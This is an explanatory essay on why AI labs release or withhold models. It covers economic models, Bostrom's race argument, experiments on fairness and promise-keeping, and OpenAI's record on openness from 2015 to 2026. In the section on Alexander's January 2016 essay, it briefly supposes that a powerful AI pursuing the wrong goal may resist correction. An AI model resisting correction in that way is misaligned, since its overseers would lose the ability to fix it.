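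AI labs mostly sell access to their models, so a rival's release hurts the leader by giving its customers a free alternative rather than by blocking a patent. But a trailing lab's hope of leading matters in a similar way. If the lab expects to overtake the leader, releasing its model would lower the price of something it plans to sell, so it may stay closed even while it trails. It loses less from a release once it has given up on leading. Anton and Yao's result implies that a lab might publish freely while its advances are modest and become secretive once they are large, even if its rank never changes.

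### The lead over the best free model

*Open Sourcing GPTs* models the release decision directly. A technology firm owns a language model of quality q, and there is also a free open model of quality q_B that nobody owns. Many software producers can build either model into their products. The firm owns a share m of these producers, which use its model without paying. The paper uses m to measure the firm's size.

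In each period the firm either opens its model permanently or keeps it closed for one more period. If it stays closed, it sets a licence price, and each outside producer decides whether the better model is worth paying for. In the paper's baseline case, a free model of quality 100 is available, so a producer would pay nothing for another of the same quality. It would pay almost twice as much for a model of quality 120 as for one of quality 110.

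Models also improve with use. Let K be the computing that the firm's own producers devote to the model and L the computing that outsiders devote to it. In the next period, quality will be

q + ψK if the model is closed, and

q + ψK + φL if it is open,

where ψ and φ measure how much inside and outside work helps. While the firm keeps its model closed, outsiders who use the free model improve that one instead.

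The firm opens its model or keeps it closed, depending on which is worth more in the long run. If its lead over the free model is small, it can't charge much, so it opens its model and benefits from outside work. Above a certain lead, it stays closed. A firm that expects to stay closed also charges less than the price that would maximise its immediate revenue, because customers who switch to the free model would make that model a stronger competitor.

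The firm's size affects this threshold. Small firms prefer to sell access, while very large firms own so many products that outsiders' work adds little to their own. Firms in between are the most willing to open their technology. To estimate where the big companies fall in this range, the paper counts the technical categories covered by patent applications on language generation. IBM's applications covered 25% of them, Google's 13% and Meta's 11%. Most uses of language models may therefore lie outside even the largest companies, though patent categories are only a rough guide to commercial uses.

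The economic model only partly supports the position explanation. It considers the firm's lead over the best free AI model, and no rival developer reacts to the firm's choices because the paper leaves competition between developers to future research. A lab that trails the frontier could still be far ahead of every open model, in which case the economic model would predict that the lab stops giving its work away.

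The paper also tests the effect of this lead using 86 language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test marked out of 100. For each 10 points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to open a model with the same lead. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies, as one would expect if complements matter. This made them about as open as non-commercial developers.

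The same data also help test whether developers keep models closed because they are dangerous. A model's absolute MMLU score has no detectable effect on whether the developer opens it, once its lead over open models is accounted for. If developers worried about total danger, they should have closed the more capable models even when free ones were nearly as good. The result fits concern about marginal risk as well as it fits the profit motive, because both depend on what a release adds to the models already available. The estimate is also too imprecise to settle the matter, since a score 10 points higher could still make a model about 6 percentage points more or less likely to be opened. And MMLU tests knowledge rather than dangerous skills.

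### Did outsiders respond to LLaMA?

In the model, a firm opens its technology only if outsiders do enough useful work. *Open Sourcing GPTs* tests whether outsiders did more work after Meta made its language model LLaMA available to researchers on 24 February 2023. It tracks activity over 21 weeks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It compares about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta with about 4,800 programmers who had worked on popular projects unrelated to AI.

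The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. The paper estimates the increase at 40% to 140%. The lower figures come from the short period before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. Public contributions rose mainly among academics, with no clear change among industry researchers.

The percentages average each person's own change, so they do not mean that total activity doubled. Activity was already rising somewhat before the release, and the paper has no data on who used LLaMA, so its causal claims are cautious. Even if LLaMA caused the increase, the work helped the whole field, and Meta could capture only part of the benefit. The evidence makes it more plausible that outsiders respond to open models, but a company deciding whether to release one would need to know how much the outsiders'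 work is worth to it.

### How open to be

*Open Sourcing GPTs* treats release as all or nothing. Qiu and colleagues let the developer choose a degree of openness ω, from just above 0 for an almost completely closed model to 1 for one that is fully public with no restrictions. Their game has two players, a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. They first agree on the developer's share δ of the revenue from closed access. The developer then chooses ω, and the specialist decides how far to raise the model's performance, from α₀ to α₁. Without regulation, the payoffs are:

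Developer: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω)

Specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

As the model becomes more open, the developer gives up its share of the revenue and gains reputation instead, at a rate ε. It pays more to document and release the model but less to run it, since the running cost c shifts to the specialist. Openness also makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve the model.

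To find the equilibrium, Qiu and colleagues start with the last move. The specialist does best to raise performance by

ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

Openness is less attractive when the model starts out better, because the developer gives up more revenue while the improvement from openness stays the same.

For example, when δ is 0.5 and ε and c are both 0.1, a developer whose model starts at a performance of 0.01 earns 0.004 if it keeps the model almost wholly closed. It earns the most, 0.047, at an openness of about 0.72, where the specialist raises performance to about 0.30. A developer that starts at 0.1 earns 0.04 with a closed model and would make a small loss at an openness of 0.72. This result relies partly on the assumptions that better models cost more to release and that reputation brings in less than sales.

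The game also implies that a developer with a weak model can be better off if someone forces it to be open, and a binding pledge might have the same effect. In one example, the model starts at 0.1, and the developer and the specialist each earn about 0.048 while it is closed. If a regulator requires an openness of 0.6 and sets a penalty of 0.05 for falling short, the developer complies and negotiates a larger share of the revenue. The developer then earns 0.058 and the specialist earns 0.109. With a strong model, such a rule can at most move money from the developer to the specialist. A lab that welcomed a commitment early on could therefore come to resent it if its model becomes strong.

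Qiu and colleagues compare their predictions with fifteen real models. They look at each model's score in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and the share of its components that the developer kept fully closed. Higher-scoring models tended to have a larger closed share, with a correlation of about 0.76. The fully open model Pythia scored 893, while Google's Gemini, with 92% of its components closed, scored 1380.

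However, this measure counts training data, code and other components alongside the weights. By that count, Meta's Llama 3 was 80% closed and OpenAI's GPT-4 was 82% closed, although people could download Llama 3 but not GPT-4. Llama 3 also scored slightly higher, at 1269 to GPT-4's 1256. Better models also tend to be newer, so the pattern could partly reflect the industry becoming more closed for other reasons.

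Their other comparison uses MMLU scores and release dates. The best open model in it, DeepSeek V3, scored 87.2% in December 2024, almost the same as the 87.3% scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model released six months earlier. But the data list Google's Gemma 2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models as closed even though their weights were public, so the gap between open and closed models is only approximate.

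### How openness changes the race

Openness may also affect who wins the race to advanced AI and how much risk the winner takes. Bostrom, who gives the main account of this, defines openness as releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely.

His central argument is that openness shrinks leads. If all labs have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more labs will be near the frontier at the end of the race. Suppose a lab has built an advanced AI and needs another six months to make it controllable. It can take the time if it is two years ahead, but if it is only one month ahead, it may have to let a less careful rival go first. A lab in a close race also can't use a safety method that makes its AI run a hundred times more slowly without falling behind.

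The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If openness halves the lead, the chance rises to 70%.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for being open. But if the last step is a single clever idea, openness could make a monopoly more likely, because a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and win. Openness may also let outsiders spot dangers that a lab's own staff would rather not see. And labs have less reason to rush if they trust the winner to share the benefits.

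Ideas that a lab publishes long before advanced AI arrives will have spread anyway by the end of the race, so early openness may do little to tighten the race. A lab could therefore publish openly at first and stop later, gaining the benefits of openness while avoiding its main danger. The drawback, Bostrom notes, is that a lab free to stop later has not credibly committed itself to sharing advanced AI.

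A lab that cares about safety could also move from open to closed, the same path that the position explanation attributes to self-interest, but its reasons would differ. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a trailing lab should close when dangerous AI is near, because its releases would still help others catch up.

Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favours openness about goals. A lab that became less open for his reasons should therefore keep sharing its safety methods. This is only a weak test of the lab's sincerity, because a lab usually loses less by giving away safety research than by giving away a model it could sell.

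### What the models leave open about motive

These economic models predict what a profit-seeking firm would do, but a real lab that does the same thing may have had another reason. *Open Sourcing GPTs* finds that OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed fits the paper's threshold, since GPT-3 was far better than any open model of the time. But a lab worried about misuse could also have kept the model closed because nothing comparable was freely available.

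Warnings about open models are just as hard to interpret. In the paper's model, a firm with a small lead gains when the open-source community becomes more productive, but a firm with a large lead loses, because its free competitor then improves faster. A firm with a large lead could therefore profit from lobbying for restrictions on open models, which gives it a reason to call them dangerous whether or not they are.

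How much a lab gives up is more informative about its motives. In the worked example, the leader loses 75 by releasing its model, so it would do so only if it valued openness itself at more than that. The trailing lab gains 5 from release, so its openness is no evidence of principle. If it closed its model instead, it would give up only 5, which a slight fear of misuse or a modest hope of taking the lead could explain.

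## Laboratory experiments on agreements made before people know their role

The formal models mostly assume that a developer will do whatever benefits it most once it knows whether it leads or trails. People in experiments are less predictable, and some give up money to keep an unenforceable promise while others abandon a rule they chose ten minutes earlier. Whether people choose fairer rules when they do not know their role is a separate question from whether they follow those rules once they learn it.

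### Choosing a rule behind the veil

In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had groups choose a principle for dividing income before the members knew which income they would get, a situation resembling Rawls's thought experiment. Rawls had predicted that people in this position would agree unanimously on the principle that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. The groups generally did agree, but they preferred a compromise that maximized the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

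Later experiments had similar results. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, people chose more equal distributions when they didn't know their own position than when they did, but only about one in seven followed Rawls's rule. The experiment also separated caution from concern for others. Men wanted equality mostly as insurance against ending up poor, while women also valued it for its own sake. If a lab pledges to share only as insurance against losing, it will no longer have that reason to share once it has won.

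*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments in which the veil of ignorance was imaginary. In one, participants judged whether a hospital should take a patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. Half the participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people. They were more likely than the others to approve of saving the nine.

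*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes another experiment, which used real money. American participants chose whether $200 would go to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India or to one that would cure one person in the United States. The researchers then carried out one participant's choice, picked at random. People who had first imagined that they could be any of the three patients chose the Indian charity more often. But the $200 came from the researchers, so participants gave up nothing of their own.

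The exercise might work only because it makes people think about probabilities or other people's points of view. To test this, Huang and colleagues asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, as a fair veil requires, and the other imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The first group later gave more support to saving the nine, although both exercises required similar thinking.

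Martin, Kusev and colleagues object in *Moral Decision Making* (2021) that this design appeals to selfishness, since a participant who is probably a pedestrian will want the car to save the pedestrians. A veil is supposed to work that way, but the objection is stronger against the claim that people became more impartial, because they may just have carried a selfish answer over to the next question. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a further experiment in which participants had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, and support for saving the larger number still rose.

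The best evidence that the exercise reduces bias comes from Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*. They asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Some participants first imagined a 50% chance of being either patient. In a first study of 414 people, 66% of this group approved, compared with 53% of those who had not done the exercise. A replication with 1,256 people found 61% and 53%, and it included enough older people to compare age groups:

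| Participant's age | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The age groups agreed almost exactly after the exercise, whereas without it people's views followed their own interests. However, the figure for older people who did the exercise comes from only 37 participants, and drops to 55% if the analysis includes people who failed a comprehension check.

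These participants knew their own age all along. A lab that knows it leads could likewise reason impartially, by asking what rule it would want if it might be any of the competitors. But the participants reasoned this way because a researcher told them to, and they gave up nothing by answering as they did.

### How a known role bends judgement

People who know their role may also read the evidence differently. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested this in 1995 by having pairs of students bargain over the damages in a lawsuit about a road accident. One student in each pair represented the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same case file. If they couldn't agree, a judge's award set the damages and both sides paid legal costs.

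Among pairs who learned their sides before reading the file, 72% settled, compared with 94% of pairs who read the file first. Both groups knew their roles by the time they bargained and had the same incentives, so the difference came from how they had read the evidence. Students who already had a side tended to read the facts as favouring it.

Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had earlier found a similar bias among negotiators who faced a costly strike if they failed to agree. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured its own interests.

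This makes it harder to distinguish the position explanation from the danger explanation. A lab that reviews the evidence on whether open models are dangerous after taking the lead already has a stake in the answer, and may honestly conclude that openness is too risky. A trailing lab might read the same studies and honestly conclude that the risk is small. Emails showing that their staff sincerely worried about safety, or sincerely didn't, would therefore not rule out an influence of competitive position. It would be more informative if a lab had written down, before it led, what evidence would persuade it to close its models.

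Bruno and colleagues asked the same 239 Italian participants how a self-driving car should behave in a crash as they learned more about their own role. At first they knew nothing about who they would be, then they learned the possible roles, and finally whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. Being personally involved made people less willing to save the greatest number, although the results also depended on the order in which they got the information. Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian find in *When merit breeds luck (or not)* that self-interest is the main driver of people's choices about redistribution when real money is at stake.

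### Keeping a promise that nobody enforces

Most of these experiments measure only people's judgements. *The social contract in the lab* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015) also tested whether people would keep an agreement after it became expensive for them.

In one experiment with 332 students in Milan and Trento, each group of four divided 60 tokens worth €0.50 each. Three powerful players in each group separately chose to take 15, 18 or 20 tokens each, and the powerless fourth player got what was left. Everyone received the same amount if all three took 15, but the fourth player received nothing if all three took 20.

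In one version, the students just played the game. In another, they first voted on a rule without knowing who would be powerless. They had to agree unanimously within ten rounds of anonymous voting, or they would get only the €3 paid for turning up. The rule was not binding, so the powerful players could ignore it.

All 69 groups that voted reached agreement, and 63 of them chose the equal split. This is less impressive than it looks, because each student had a one in four chance of being powerless and anyone could break the agreement later. A student who planned to take 20 tokens could still vote for equality, just as a lab that plans to break its word can make an unenforceable pledge.

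What the powerful players did next is more informative:

| Tokens taken | No agreement | After an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (equal share) | under 5% | 46% |
| 20 (maximum) | about 74% | 37% |

The remaining players took 18. On these figures, the powerless player would get about 2 tokens on average without an agreement and 8 with one, which is still only about half of the 15 tokens that nearly every group had promised.

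The position explanation does not predict this difference. The powerful players had the same role, options and payoffs in both versions, but ten times as many took the equal share when they had agreed to it beforehand. A promise can change what people do even when they could profit from breaking it. But more than a third of the powerful players who had agreed to the equal share still took everything they could, within a single session.

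Players usually did what they expected the others to do, whether that was keeping the agreement or taking 20. Once Faillo and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the agreement had no detectable further effect, so a simple explanation based on principle doesn't fit the results either. They asked about expectations only after the players had chosen, so some players may have given answers that excused their choices. However, players earned money for guessing correctly, and a statistical test found no sign that choices had shaped beliefs.

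Faillo and colleagues also tried replacing one of the three powerful players with someone from another group. About half the players kept their agreement when the group stayed the same. With a newcomer, the share was 39% when the others did not know which rule the newcomer had agreed to before, and 44% when they did. Nearly all the newcomers had chosen the equal split in their old groups, so commitment to the same rule was apparently not enough, and players trusted the people who had made the agreement with them.

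In an earlier and smaller game by Sacconi and Faillo, most players kept the fair rule they had agreed on. Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021) later studied climate agreements in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, where people played in sequence, like generations that inherit a shared resource. The veil was very effective at getting them to agree on a sustainable path, but voluntary compliance remained an open problem because even small incentives to defect interfered with it.

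### Trailing first, then leading

The experiments closest to an AI lab's situation are in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). In five online studies, 2,508 people took part in a tree-harvesting game in which some players' fields had far more trees than others. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could help the players with the poorest fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. A bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus.

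Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose. In four of the five studies, the odds of choosing the rule that helped the worst-off were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high among those who didn't know. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, which called the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their results. People may need to see a choice described in words before they think of it as a question of fairness.

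After the round, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose now. Some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off moved from a poor field to a rich one, so their old rule would no longer benefit them. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen the rule behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field was poor when they chose.

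The second group resembles a trailing lab that pledges openness because openness helps labs that are behind. When their position improved, 70% changed their minds, as the position explanation predicts. Likewise, of those who had knowingly chosen the rule that favoured their rich field, only 33% kept to it when they moved to a poor one. A lab that closes its models when it takes the lead and opens them again when it falls behind would be following the same pattern.

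The 66% figure counts against the view that position explains everything, but the veil may have contributed less to it than Weidinger and colleagues suggest. People who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the worst-off out of self-interest. People behind the veil didn't know whether they would benefit, so those who chose the rule probably included a larger share who cared about fairness. The gap between 66% and 30% may therefore partly reflect who chose the rule in each case rather than how the veil changed them.

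This distinction matters less for judging AI labs, because both readings fit the earlier argument that an underdog's pledge is weak evidence of principle. If OpenAI's founders saw Google as the clear favourite in 2015, the 30% figure is the more relevant comparison.

Both figures need caution because the second choice was hypothetical. Participants who stuck to their rule gave up nothing, and even the highest harvesting bonus was only £1.50. Participants had also just explained their choice of rule in writing, which may have made some reluctant to contradict themselves. When participants knew that the other players were computer programs, the veil no longer had a detectable effect on whether they stuck to their choice.

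### From students to AI labs

A student who kept the equal split in the token game gave up at most €2.50. A leading AI lab that gives away its best model could lose billions. Fewer people would probably keep their word with that much money at stake, and the climate experiment suggests that compliance is fragile even when the stakes are low. But the game was anonymous, so the players had no reputation to protect. A lab makes its promises in public, to employees who can resign and customers who can complain. That could make a pledge more durable than the experiments suggest, at least while the penalty for breaking it is large compared with the gain.

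The longer timescale probably makes pledges harder for labs to keep. The students made an agreement and were tempted to break it within one session, and Weidinger and colleagues' basic studies took about 11 minutes. OpenAI's openness pledge had to last for years, during which people left, others joined, and the company took on investors who had never promised anything. A student who wanted to keep an agreement could do so alone, but a chief executive might have to persuade a board and the company's funders. None of the experiments here reproduces these conditions. The closest is the version of the token game with newcomers, in which a single newcomer made people less confident that the others would comply.

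Experimenters also assign advantages by chance, while a leading AI lab can believe it earned its lead. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) ran division games in Oxford and Cape Town in which participants either earned their starting amounts or got them at random. Relatively well-off people respected the starting differences more when participants had earned them, but relatively poor people made no such distinction. Leading labs may therefore feel entitled to keep what they have built, and find a promise to share it less fair than when they made it. People might have some of this feeling even behind a veil. SIDE-ISLE's *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice* describes an experiment in which people behind a veil about unequal starting points tended to choose rules that corrected for arbitrary differences while still rewarding individuals.

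The largest difference between the experiments and the labs may be that the students made promises to each other. Every member of a group had agreed to the equal split, and people kept to it mainly when they expected the others to. OpenAI made its openness pledge alone, so the pledge could not create an expectation that Google would be open too. By this reasoning, a lab might abandon openness because its rivals are secretive, even if it is still behind them. This would not follow from explanations based on a lab's position, on danger or on the cost of computing, and none of these games included danger or computing costs.

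## OpenAI's record on openness, 2015 to 2026

Three weeks after OpenAI promised to be open, one of its founders privately told the others that the lab should share less as powerful AI came closer. Lawsuits have since made public many of the founders' emails and parts of a private journal. These documents show how the founders rated their chances against Google, what they thought openness was good for, and when they realised how much money they would need.

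### The promise of December 2015

In its founding announcement, published on 11 December 2015, OpenAI encouraged publication, offered to share any patents, and promised to "freely collaborate with others across many institutions". It said that as a non-profit it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though it also expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies".

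OpenAI's launch announcement originally included a safety qualifier that is missing from its website today. The website now says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reprinted the announcement on launch day, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. Altman's draft of 8 December included the phrase "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" and didn't mention safety, so the founders seem to have added the qualifier in the last few days before launch. It is unclear when it disappeared from the website, but its absence makes the founding promise look more sweeping than it was.

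Altman promised more in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quoted at length. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said it would "just be open source and useable by everyone". He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." But in private he had already allowed for exceptions. In June 2015 he suggested to Elon Musk, his future co-chair and OpenAI's largest early donor, that they keep discussing which work to open-source. In a November email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

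The founders wrote the announcement largely for the people they hoped to hire. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, wanted it to appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)". Musk said, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." They had good reason to focus on this because they couldn't match their rivals' pay. In February 2016 OpenAI was trying to hire a researcher who earned about $765,000 a year at Google in cash and stock. It was paying its founding team salaries of $275,000, plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran.

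A lab that is unlikely to lead expects to lose little by making a pledge and can gain more than that in recruits, as in the earlier example of a lab with a 10% chance of leading. These emails show that OpenAI's founders saw their public message as a way to recruit, but they could also have been sincere, since people who believe in openness need staff too.

### The email of January 2016

In an essay published six days after the launch, Alexander argued that open AI research could be disastrous. His main worry was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it very quickly. He imagined a system as clever as a cow on 1 January and beyond any human by 1 February. He thought the last stretch might be short for machines because it had been short for humans, who took millions of years to evolve but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons.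 Once researchers had the basic principles, he thought, they might need only more computing power.

Alexander then argued that openness in such a world would let the most careless developer determine how soon a powerful AI is run. A careful developer who has worked out how to build one will want to test it for a long time, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal may resist correction. But if she has published her work, a careless developer can download it, run it on a large computer and skip the tests. If AI instead improves slowly and stays easy to control, openness prevents a monopoly. He accepted this advantage but thought a monopoly was much less frightening than losing control of AI.

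On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the court records leave out, sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had summarised the argument and largely accepted that it would apply in the future. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

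Sutskever tied the change to how close anyone was to building AI, not to whether OpenAI was winning. This is the danger explanation, written years before OpenAI had a dangerous model. It resembles Bostrom's later reasoning that early openness does little to tighten the final race. But the only benefit of sharing Sutskever mentioned was recruitment. By that reasoning, a lab would have less need to share once it could attract people in other ways, such as high pay or the best results.

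The founders made the idea partly public. In March 2016, a fact-checker from *Wired* magazine sent Brockman some questions, and he drafted a reply for Musk to approve. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In April, *Wired* reported that OpenAI might not open-source everything it made.

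### Google's lead and the cost of computing

OpenAI's founders knew they were behind. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding because the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day he told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but said he liked their odds. Two months later he guessed that Google's subsidiary DeepMind probably had a better than 10% chance of building a true thinking machine within two or three years.

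At first, OpenAI's founders didn't think money would decide the race. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that huge computing clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role". If he was right, a small lab with a good reputation could beat a rich one, and openness was a sensible way to compete.

By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of machines, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. In July he estimated that OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, which do most of the computation in training AI. He thought Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI groups, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, expected spending to grow exponentially, and guessed that AGI would require up to $10 billion of hardware.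 Brockman's plan that month was for OpenAI to remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit company that also made hardware.

Donations would not have covered OpenAI's costs. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a small part of the announced $1 billion. Brockman wrote in his journal for November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that Musk predicted donors would "run to the hills" on hearing the figure of $10 billion. Two months later, Brockman told Musk that fundraising conversations had shown some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

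The founders disagreed about whether OpenAI could still win. In January 2018 Musk wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December, after leaving the board, he put its chance of being relevant at 0% unless its resources changed dramatically. Brockman, by contrast, ranked OpenAI's program for the video game Dota alongside DeepMind's AlphaZero as one of the two major demonstrations of the past five years. The people who stayed to run OpenAI were more hopeful than Musk, its main donor, but both sides thought it needed far more money.

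Records like these can distinguish a change of circumstances from a change of heart. OpenAI promised to work free of financial pressure when its research director thought talent mattered more than computing power. It gave up its purely non-profit structure after he decided he had been wrong. The founders had underestimated how much competing would cost, rather than foreseeing the cost and later becoming unwilling to pay it.

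### Karpathy's argument against open research

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to work for Musk at Tesla, gave Musk a reason why a trailing lab should stop publishing. He thought that the core algorithms of AI had changed little since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. Rivals could copy published ideas almost at once, unlike data centres. He warned that a lab that couldn't seriously compete but published its research "might in fact be making things worse", because Google would take its ideas for free and use them at a much larger scale.

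Suppose OpenAI finds a method that doubles what each chip can do. By Sutskever's estimates, if OpenAI keeps the method secret, Google's advantage in effective computing falls from about 167:1 to about 83:1. If OpenAI publishes it, the ratio returns to about 167:1, because Google gains the equivalent of 100,000 extra chips and OpenAI gains 600.

Karpathy thought the leader benefits most from any good idea, whoever has it, because the leader has the most hardware to run it on. If he was right, a lab that wants to catch up should keep its best ideas secret. This conflicts with the usual view that trailing developers lose little by being open. In the earlier release example, the help that the trailing lab's openness gave its rivals counted only 5 against it, on the assumption that a leader has little to learn from the labs behind it.

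The argument is weaker if the leader would soon have found the same idea anyway, or if publishing brings in researchers who have more ideas. Karpathy also had a stake in the conclusion, since he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his employer. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it "exactly right". The most famous case of such copying went in the other direction, with OpenAI building its GPT models on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017.

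OpenAI's leaders may never have acted on Karpathy's advice. An hour before Karpathy sent it, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI should keep "the other actors honest and open via leading by example". But he also wrote in the same email, "We don't encourage paper writing." Two years earlier, OpenAI had promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. That promise also covered blog posts and code, and Brockman was explaining why OpenAI had few papers at a conference Google dominated. Even so, OpenAI's support for publishing had clearly weakened while it was still behind.

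### From the Charter to GPT-4

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. The Charter gave no commercial reason, though OpenAI was then looking for investors and, by its founders' account, trailed Google badly.

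OpenAI first held back an important model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue almost any text in fluent English, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and two graduate students built and released their own copy of the full model. OpenAI then released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

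When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it was ahead in generating text, though not in money or computing power. Its commercial plans were also well advanced. In March 2019, 25 days after the announcement, it set up a company that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first round. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

Few people now think GPT-2 was dangerous. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the concern "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing stronger systems step by step so that society can adjust. The fear may still have been sincere, since OpenAI gave the model away once the fear had faded, even though it had taken on investors by then.

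OpenAI treated GPT-3 differently. In June 2020 it began selling access to the model through an API and did not release the weights. It gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for research, the model was too large and expensive for most people to run themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. The second reason was weak, since a lab can sell access to a model and also let others download it. In September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. This time OpenAI was clearly ahead of every other developer that had publicly shown a language model.

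OpenAI released GPT-2's weights but never released GPT-3's, even after comparable models became free to download in 2023. By then, releasing GPT-3's weights could not have added much danger.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it no longer explained how it had built the model. Its technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. A separate document described the risks OpenAI had tested for, which partly kept the Charter's promise to share safety research.

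Sutskever told *The Verge* that month that competition was, for the moment, a more important reason than safety, though he expected safety to matter more later. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "We were wrong." He thought that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

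That answer fits poorly with his 2016 email, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being and expected to share less later. If OpenAI was only following this plan, it was not wrong in 2015. He may have come to think that even early openness was a mistake, or he may have been simplifying for a reporter. Either way, he was open about the commercial motive, which the email had not mentioned.

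OpenAI still released some of its work openly in these years. In September 2022 it released the code and weights of Whisper, a very good speech-recognition model, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Speech recognition was not its main product, and cheap transcription gives people more text to feed into a language model.

### DeepSeek and the return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Eleven days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. In the same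 session he predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years.

Altman had reversed Sutskever's 2023 position that openness was the mistake. Sutskever had left OpenAI in May 2024, so the company's stated view may have depended partly on who spoke for it. But free models had also become much better in those two years, and less than two weeks before Altman said he regretted the policy, one of them had embarrassed his company.

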